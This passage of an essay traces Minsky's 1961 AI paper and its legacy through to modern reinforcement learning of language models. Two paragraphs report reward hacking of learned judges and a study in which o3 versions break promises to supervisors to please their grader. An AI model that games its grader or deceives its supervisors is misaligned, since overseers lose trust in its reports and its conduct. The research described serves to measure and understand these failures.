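*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports success with the crude kind of credit that Minsky distrusted. DeepSeek trained a model, R1-Zero, on problems with checkable answers, rewarding only a correct final answer and the required format. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and training compared each answer's reward with the group's average. Ignoring the format reward, if four of the 16 were correct, each correct answer would get a credit of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Every token in an answer received the same credit, including those in useless or mistaken steps. The model's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

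Scale is part of the explanation, since the run involved some 5.3 million answers, enough for much of the misplaced credit to average out. The starting point probably mattered more. R1-Zero began as a language model that had already learned to predict text, a task that gives a correction at every token, much as Samuel's program got one at every move. It could therefore solve some competition problems before the rewards began. This is Minsky's "advanced resources" alternative, although he probably would not have expected a neural net to acquire those resources by learning to predict text.

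Uniform credit works less well when a model acts as an agent, using software tools over many turns. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, cites a programming setup in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. If an attempt fails because of one bad action on the third turn, dozens of correct later actions get the same penalty. Developers can train a critic, similar to Minsky's reward-predicting unit, to estimate how well an attempt is going. But *GraphHCA* (2026) points out that critics take a lot of computation to train at this scale, especially when rewards are rare.

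Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ProCredit*, return to local goals. In one example, the task is to move a wake-up alarm earlier and switch off the others. An attempt that leaves one alarm on fails, and ordinary training treats it like an attempt that did nothing. ProCredit reruns the task's checks after every turn and gives credit for any increase in the share passed. In one test with the smallest model, it completed 71.5% of tasks, compared with 67.5% for the best method that rewarded only the outcome. With the largest model, the lead shrank to 0.2 points, though it was wider on a harder test. Adding the final share of checks passed to the whole attempt's score brought no consistent gain, so the improvement seems to come from the timing of the credit. The method requires someone to write the checks beforehand.

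Value drift also resembles a modern problem called *reward hacking*, in which models learn to exploit the errors of learned judges. Because of this, DeepSeek avoided learned judges for R1-Zero's reasoning tasks. It used them for the later R1 model, including one trained on another DeepSeek model's preferences between pairs of answers. But it limited them to the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, because more steps could lead to reward hacking.

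Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied a different fault, in which a model pursues the approval of its *grader*, the automated process that scores its work, instead of what its developers want. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training and made two copies of each. They used invented documents to teach one copy that the grader rewarded finishing the task and the other that it rewarded honesty. The models then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task. A version from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time when taught that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when taught that it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version the figures were 40% and 24%, so the model had become more sensitive to the grader during training.

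Minsky feared that a machine's values would diverge from its trainer's judgements, while reward-seeking models follow those judgements too closely. In both cases, the machine may not do what its trainer intended once the trainer is gone. Minsky hoped a machine could eventually become autonomous, but Højmark and colleagues note that nothing makes a reward-seeking model follow its developers' intentions when no grader is present.

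### Solomonoff's method of prediction

Rewards do not explain how a machine can predict events it has never encountered. Ray Solomonoff proposed considering every program for a given computer that would print the data recorded so far. Most of these programs would go on to print something more, and each continuation is a prediction. Shorter programs get more weight. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (Wan and Mei, 2025) gives a version of the formula in which each extra bit of length halves a program's weight.

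Suppose the data are 010101 and only two programs fit. A 10-bit program repeats "01" forever, and a 13-bit program prints 010101 and then only 1s. The shorter program has 2³ = 8 times the weight, so the next digit is 0 with probability 8/9. The method still gives the longer program a probability of 1/9, and if the next digit is 1, only that program still fits.

Minsky saw "obvious defects" in the proposal but thought it might lead to a systematic mathematics of discovery. A program that is short on one computer may be long on another, so he wanted proof that the predictions did not depend too much on the choice of computer, though it was not yet clear what form such a result would take. Mathematicians have since proved that if a translator between two computers' languages takes c bits, switching computers changes the weights by a factor of at most 2^c, however much data there is. This bound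 is more reassuring for long records than for short ones, since even a 20-bit translator allows a factor of about a million. There is also no program that can calculate the weights exactly, although a program can approximate them ever more closely.

Wan and Mei argue that language models approximate Solomonoff's method. Predicting text and compressing it are closely related, because a token to which a model assigns probability 1/8 takes three bits to encode, and better predictions give shorter codes. Minsky had already remarked that finding a good grammar for some data is much the same problem as finding an efficient encoding. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) takes the opposite view to Wan and Mei, and holds that self-improving AI will require models made of explicit symbols. Despite the link with compression, training a language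 model falls short of Solomonoff's method, because it adjusts the weights of one network and never compares all the programs that would fit the data.

### How neural nets overtook designed programs

By 2026 neural nets were proving theorems far harder than any program built on the 1961 plan could prove, contrary to Minsky's prediction that they would never rival designed programs. In *Perceptrons*, he and Papert had acknowledged a small possibility of progress with machines with several layers: "Perhaps some powerful convergence theorem will be discovered." *Astronomia ex machina* (2022), a history of neural networks in astronomy, notes that no method of training such machines was widely known in the West at the time.

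*Backpropagation*, which became popular in the 1980s, changed this by solving the credit assignment problem inside a net. Suppose a tiny net multiplies its input, 1, by a weight of 2 and the result by a weight of 3. It gives 6 when the right answer is 5. A small increase in the first weight would raise the output by three times as much, and a small increase in the second would raise it by twice as much, so both should come down, the first weight by more. Backpropagation calculates these effects one layer at a time, working backwards from the output. A single backward pass covers every weight in the net, whereas hill-climbing by changing one weight at a time would take a billion trials for a billion weights. Backpropagation requires units whose output varies smoothly. Rosenblatt's all-or-nothing units run into the mesa phenomenon, because most small changes in their weights have no effect.

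Large nets also needed data and computing power. Text provides plenty of data without a human trainer, because the actual next word is always available to check a prediction. A reader commenting on the essay *the perceptron controversy* argues that early computers reused a small amount of circuitry because it was expensive, while a large net needs many connections working at once. On this view, knowing about backpropagation in 1961 would not have helped much.

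In 2019 Richard Sutton, a leading researcher in reinforcement learning, argued in his essay "The Bitter Lesson" that in chess, Go, speech recognition and vision, general methods that could exploit more computing power had eventually beaten methods built on researchers' own knowledge of the subject. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a former director of the MIT laboratory, replied that people had only moved their ingenuity elsewhere. For example, image-recognition networks can find an object anywhere in a picture largely because their designers made them apply the same units at every position.

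Today's systems also rely on designed search procedures, software tools and answer checkers. Most of this is compatible with Sutton's argument, because search is one of the two general methods he recommends (the other is learning), and a proof checker contains the rules of logic but no advice on finding proofs. DeepSeek's experience fits his view fairly well. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so for R1 the company added thousands of examples in a more human style and a reward for keeping to one language. The language reward made the text more readable but left the model slightly worse at solving problems.

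## How far the paper guided the MIT group's research

The MIT group was working along the lines of "Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence" at least two years before Minsky published it. Each January, the group set out its objectives under the title *Artificial Intelligence* in a progress report of MIT's Research Laboratory of Electronics. In 1959, McCarthy and Minsky wrote there that interesting problems have enormous spaces of possible solutions, and that heuristic methods must replace the search of such a space with "a hierarchy of searches over simpler spaces". That sentence summarizes the case for planning in "Steps". They cited the talk Minsky had given at Teddington two months earlier.

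In *Artificial Intelligence* (1963), Minsky repeated those words and added the 1961 paper to the citation. So the paper recorded an existing programme, and the group then used it as a reference. But the citation is weak evidence that the paper guided anyone's work. Minsky cited the paper, the Teddington talk and his bibliography together for the words "heuristic methods", and did not connect the paper to any particular project.

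### McCarthy's share

The paper is about how programs should solve problems, but in 1959 most of the group's effort went into making computers easier to instruct. McCarthy and Minsky thought the main obstacle was the time it took to write a program and test an idea. McCarthy had proposed two remedies, and one was LISP, a programming language for handling symbolic expressions. LISP stores x + 3 as a list such as (PLUS X 3), so a program can take a formula apart and rearrange it. The other was the advice taker, a planned program that would accept statements of fact as well as commands. In McCarthy's example, someone tells it that he is at his desk at home, that his car is at home too, and that he wants to get to the airport. The program would work out that he should walk to the car and drive.

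LISP advanced faster. A year later, McCarthy and Minsky reported that a compiled LISP program had taken 0.6 minutes to finish a calculation that the older, interpreted version had not finished in 30. McCarthy added that people who tried to make machines improve their own programs spent most of their effort "fighting the language" the programs were written in. Minsky and a colleague had also begun to program the advice taker, starting with routines for goals that require subgoals, so the project combined the two founders' interests. By January 1963 Minsky and a student were running preliminary versions, but McCarthy had left for Stanford University.

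### Eight projects and five areas

The 1963 statement lists eight areas of work. Some correspond to parts of the paper, and others have no counterpart in it:

| Area in 1963 | Work under way | Nearest part of the 1961 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Differential equations | James Slagle had finished a program for first-year calculus and was extending it | Search and planning |
| Resource allocation | Conflicting goals in chess, and the simpler game of Kalah | Search and planning |
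| Visual images | Picture analogies, a drawing system, descriptions of solid objects | Pattern recognition |
| Verbal descriptions | The advice taker, and programs that interpret English | None |
| Mathematical aids | Proof checking and the theory of computation | None |
| Mechanical hand | Plans to extend an earlier computer-controlled hand | None |
| Neural nets | Theories of how connections change with experience | Learning, though the paper left out most work on nets |
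| Time-sharing | A computer laboratory for mathematicians and physicists | The closing prediction about people working with machines |

The first three areas match the paper well, but members of the group were already working on chess, calculus and picture description in January 1959. The match therefore reflects common origins more than the paper's influence. None of the eight areas was devoted to induction, and learning came up only under neural nets. Even that project fit poorly with the statement's opening, where Minsky still promised to program the necessary abstractions directly "rather than by simulating hypothetical physiological structures".

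### What the students took up

Slagle's calculus program used the subgoal method that Minsky had described in discussing the Logic Theory program. To integrate x² + x cos x, for instance, such a program can split the sum into two integrals. It can then look up the first in a table and pick a method for the second, which may leave another integral to solve. Slagle's program had solved some simple problems by early 1960, so he developed it alongside the paper.

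Thomas Evans's analogy program has a closer connection with the paper's ideas about description. In 1961 Minsky had written that the structure of the names a machine gives to classes would have "a crucial influence" on its mental world, because it determines what the machine can conveniently think about. Evans's program answered a familiar kind of IQ question: figure A is to figure B as C is to which of these? In *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence* (1971), Minsky and Papert give its main idea in four steps:

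1. Describe figures A and C.
2. Change the description of A until it describes B.
3. Describe that change.
4. Make the same change to the description of C. If the result fits one answer much better than the others, choose it. Otherwise, start again with different descriptions.

Suppose a big circle moves down from A to B, and C contains a big triangle instead. "Move the big circle down" does not apply to C, but "move the big figure down" does, so the program has to find a description that covers both cases. The program did about as well as 15-year-olds on standard tests of this kind, but it could handle only this kind of problem and did not improve with experience.

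Students also took up language, which the paper had left out. In 1963 Daniel Bobrow was working on algebra problems in ordinary English. By 1970 Terry Winograd had a program that could discuss a table of toy blocks and move them with a simulated arm. In one session, the user defined a "steeple" as a stack of two cubes and a pyramid, and the program built one. When the user asked why it had picked up a pyramid, the program replied that it had done so to get rid of it. The user asked why several more times, and each answer moved from a subgoal to the goal above it, until the program gave the user's request as the reason.

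The subgoals belong to the tradition that Minsky had surveyed, but the grammar did not come from his paper. Winograd drew partly on the work of the linguist Michael Halliday, and his program worked out the meaning of a sentence while still analysing its grammar. Minsky and Papert printed the session in their *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971* (1970). They warned that it used most of the program's vocabulary, and that the program would not do as well if the user changed the subject and could not even discuss the faces and edges of its blocks.

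Patrick Winston's 1970 program learned what an arch is from four examples. The teacher first showed it two upright blocks with a third across the top, and it stored a description of the parts and their relations. The teacher then showed it a similar structure with the uprights touching and told it that this was not an arch. The program compared the two descriptions and added a rule that the uprights must not touch. A third structure, also not an arch, lacked the support relations, so the program made support compulsory. The last example was an arch with a wedge on top instead of a brick. The program found the smallest of its stored classes that included both shapes, and so allowed the top to be any prism.

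Winston's method is much closer to Minsky's hope that a machine would learn something definite from one experience than to the small adjustments of probability that take up much of the paper's section on learning. It also depends on a well-chosen training sequence, as Minsky expected, because examples in the wrong order can permanently mislead the program. The program could also generalise from too little evidence. After seeing columns of three and four blocks, it concluded that a column could have any number, because "integer" was the smallest class it had that contained both three and four.

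The arch program spans three of the paper's five areas. It recognises objects by matching descriptions, learns by changing those descriptions, and performs induction when it generalises from them. Because its comparison of two scenes is itself a description, the program could also solve some of Evans's analogy problems with little modification.

### Why Minsky and Papert dropped the division

In their December 1970 proposal to ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, Minsky and Papert wrote that they could "no longer separate programs cleanly" into what they called traditional parts and phases. Their examples of these were the five areas from Minsky's 1961 paper, plus optimisation.

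Minsky and Papert had come to this view largely through work on vision. In their *1968–1969 Progress Report* (1969), they explained why most earlier scene-analysis programs had failed. Those programs typically worked in a fixed order, removing noise from a picture, enhancing features, finding edges, grouping them into objects, and identifying the objects. Each stage passed its mistakes to the next, so reliability fell with every step, as it does in a long plan. If five independent stages were each right 90% of the time, all five would be right only 59% of the time.

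Better components would help, but an early stage often lacks the knowledge it needs. A faint line might be the edge of a block, a crack, a shadow or a reflection, and the program may not be able to tell which until it has some idea of what the object is. Arnold Griffith's line-finding program therefore let a later stage send an earlier one back to look again:

1. A quick first pass finds some lines. It often misses real ones but seldom proposes false ones.
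2. A second stage checks whether the lines form complete, reasonably shaped regions. If not, it lists places where a line may be missing.
3. The program returns to the picture and applies slower, more sensitive tests at those places only.

The second stage proposed tens of lines rather than thousands, and checking for a line in a known place takes much less computation than searching the whole picture for one. Minsky and Papert called this kind of organisation a *heterarchy*, a term they took from Warren McCulloch, to distinguish it from a hierarchy in which information moves in one direction. They wanted to extend it to the whole system. If a line faded out gradually, for example, the program might classify it as a reflection on a shiny surface, use that to identify the object, and change how the mechanical hand approached it.

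Griffith's program was good evidence for heterarchy on a small scale, but the larger system was still a plan. Minsky and Papert admitted that their complete vision system was "essentially hierarchical" and that they did not yet understand how to let its parts communicate freely. They proposed to put a central executive program in charge for the time being.

They planned to write the new system in PLANNER, Carl Hewitt's programming language. It lets a programmer use "A implies B" as a plain statement, as an instruction to record B whenever A turns up, or as advice to try proving A when the goal is B. This is close to what McCarthy, the group's other founder, had wanted from the advice taker, so the research programme that replaced the five areas drew partly on his ideas too.

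By 1983, as Minsky noted, pattern recognition outside the MIT group had become a separate field with its own journals, and AI journals no longer accepted papers on it.

### Power and knowledge

Minsky and Papert also changed their minds about what programs most needed. They described a typical theorem-proving program that starts from a set of facts, such as the axioms of an algebraic theory or statements about pencils on desks and desks in houses. The program does well when the facts are few and carefully chosen, but when its makers relax those limits, the search grows exponentially and the program slows to a halt.

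The remedy under the *power* theory is more computation or better general methods, such as parallel computers and improved search. The remedy under the *knowledge* theory is better ways to express, recognise and use what people know about particular subjects. Minsky and Papert favoured the knowledge theory, although they called the contrast a caricature and doubted that anyone held either theory in its extreme form.

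In one of Minsky and Papert's examples, an engineer analyses a machine as if its parts were perfectly rigid and had no friction. The equations give an absurd result, infinite resistance at a certain frequency. The engineer keeps the result because he knows it probably marks a resonance in the real machine. He then builds a more realistic model and studies it near that frequency. This is Minsky's 1961 advice to plan with a simplified problem, but with more attention to the knowledge that makes the simplification useful. They called such simplified models *micro-worlds* and wanted to build a collection of them.

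Everyday knowledge was harder for programs to handle. In a fable, a fox praises a crow's voice and asks it to sing so that it will drop its meat. A child can say whether the fox really thought the crow had a lovely voice. Minsky and Papert argued that to answer the same question, a program would need to know about flattery, and before that, to know that people say things for reasons other than to state facts. In their view, simpler English or stronger logic would not help.

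They thought that the amount of such knowledge was large but finite, and that "less than a million statements" might be enough for a powerful intelligence to find its way in the real world. They gave no calculation for this figure, but it made the project look manageable, since a person writing one statement a minute for 2,000 hours a year would reach a million in a little over eight years. In 1971 they sounded less confident, writing that the common-sense knowledge needed to get to the airport could fill a small book and that each new problem area "fills a new catalogue".

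Minsky and Papert judged that the large amount of work on perceptrons in the 1960s had been a "serious deflection" from the goal of building a science of artificial intelligence, and they suspected that formal theorem proving was becoming another. They were not encouraging their students to pursue theorem proving in their experimental work. They made these judgments while seeking money for a rival programme. Neural nets had also been one of the group's own eight areas in 1963, and Minsky and Papert still valued the mathematics from their perceptron research.

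Their objection extended to Samuel's checkers program, which Minsky had admired in 1961. In 1971 they called it an outstanding example of learning by adjusting numbers, but argued that such learning leads to a dead end because the numbers have no separate meaning that other parts of a program can use. When a knight can attack a rook and a queen at once, for example, a conventional chess program reports only a lower score, when it should report the threat itself so that the search can look for defences. They also suspected, but could not prove, that no method of small successive improvements could train nets with several layers. Backpropagation later trained such nets in this way.

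### Winston's testimony

Winston made the strongest claim for the paper's influence. In GetSmarter's *The Early History of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he says that Alan Turing's 1950 paper "told us we could do this" and that Minsky's "told us what to do". In a 2015 lecture, he called Minsky's paper perhaps the most important in the field. But Winston had been Minsky's student and took over as director of the laboratory in the early 1970s, and he made these remarks more than fifty years after the paper came out.

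His remark cannot be quite right about the group's founders, who already knew in 1959 much of what they wanted to do. It is more plausible for students who came later. Mitchell's description of the paper as a status report also fits the early records better. Winston thought the paper's main point was that no single method or representation could fully explain intelligence. On that reading, the group was still following the paper in 1970 even as it dropped the five areas, because heterarchy was a way to make many methods work together.

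Winston had MIT students read the paper in 2006 for a course assignment, *Broken Glass Diagrams*. He warned them that it was "a slog in parts" and that Minsky's explanations were often telegraphic or vague. In an earlier version of the assignment, from MIT OpenCourseWare, he asked how far the section on learning anticipated the arch program. The assignments show that the paper was still taught at MIT long after it was published, but the arch program was Winston's own work, and in setting that question he already saw it as part of the paper's legacy.

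### Dreyfus and the "toy" problems

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought that the field's early successes were no evidence of progress towards general intelligence. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), he divided intelligent activity into four types and argued that programmers could handle only two. He thought the other two depended on human ways of dealing with information and would require an entirely different sort of computer, of which the brain was the only existing example. He later called the mistake of treating early success as evidence of such progress the "first-step fallacy", a name he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel.

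Papert replied in 1968 with *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, in which a section headed "Computers Can't Play Chess" is followed by one headed "Nor Can Dreyfus". The 1970 proposal gives a more useful answer, although it does not name Dreyfus. Minsky and Papert admitted that AI did well by human standards only on "toy" problems, such as puzzles and games, which require little contact with the rest of reality. On tasks that require an understanding of space, time or people's desires, they wrote, programs "hardly approach the competence of a small child".

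They therefore accepted much of Dreyfus's description of existing programs, but they blamed the programs' limits on a lack of knowledge, while he thought digital computers were the wrong kind of machine. A program that knows about blocks may be no closer to understanding flattery than one that plays checkers, so their reply depended on joining many micro-worlds into a general understanding, which they had not yet shown they could do.

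The knowledge programme's main commercial success was expert systems, which apply specialists' rules to narrow subjects. Minsky described them in 1983 as a new industry. Common sense proved much harder. Douglas Lenat's Cyc project, which began in 1984, encoded well over a million statements without achieving general human-like understanding. In 2015, Winston was still writing common-sense rules for a program. Given a summary of *Macbeth* that said only that Macbeth murdered Duncan, the program could infer that Duncan was dead. Winston's group had to word the summaries so that the program could parse them.

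Language models can now answer the question about the fox and the crow without anyone writing them a theory of flattery. They run on digital computers, contrary to what Dreyfus expected. They acquired their knowledge from text using enormous computing power, so the choice between power and knowledge looks less sharp than it did in 1970. Minsky and Papert's complaint about learned numbers still has some force, because it is hard to tell from a model's weights what it has learned about flattery.
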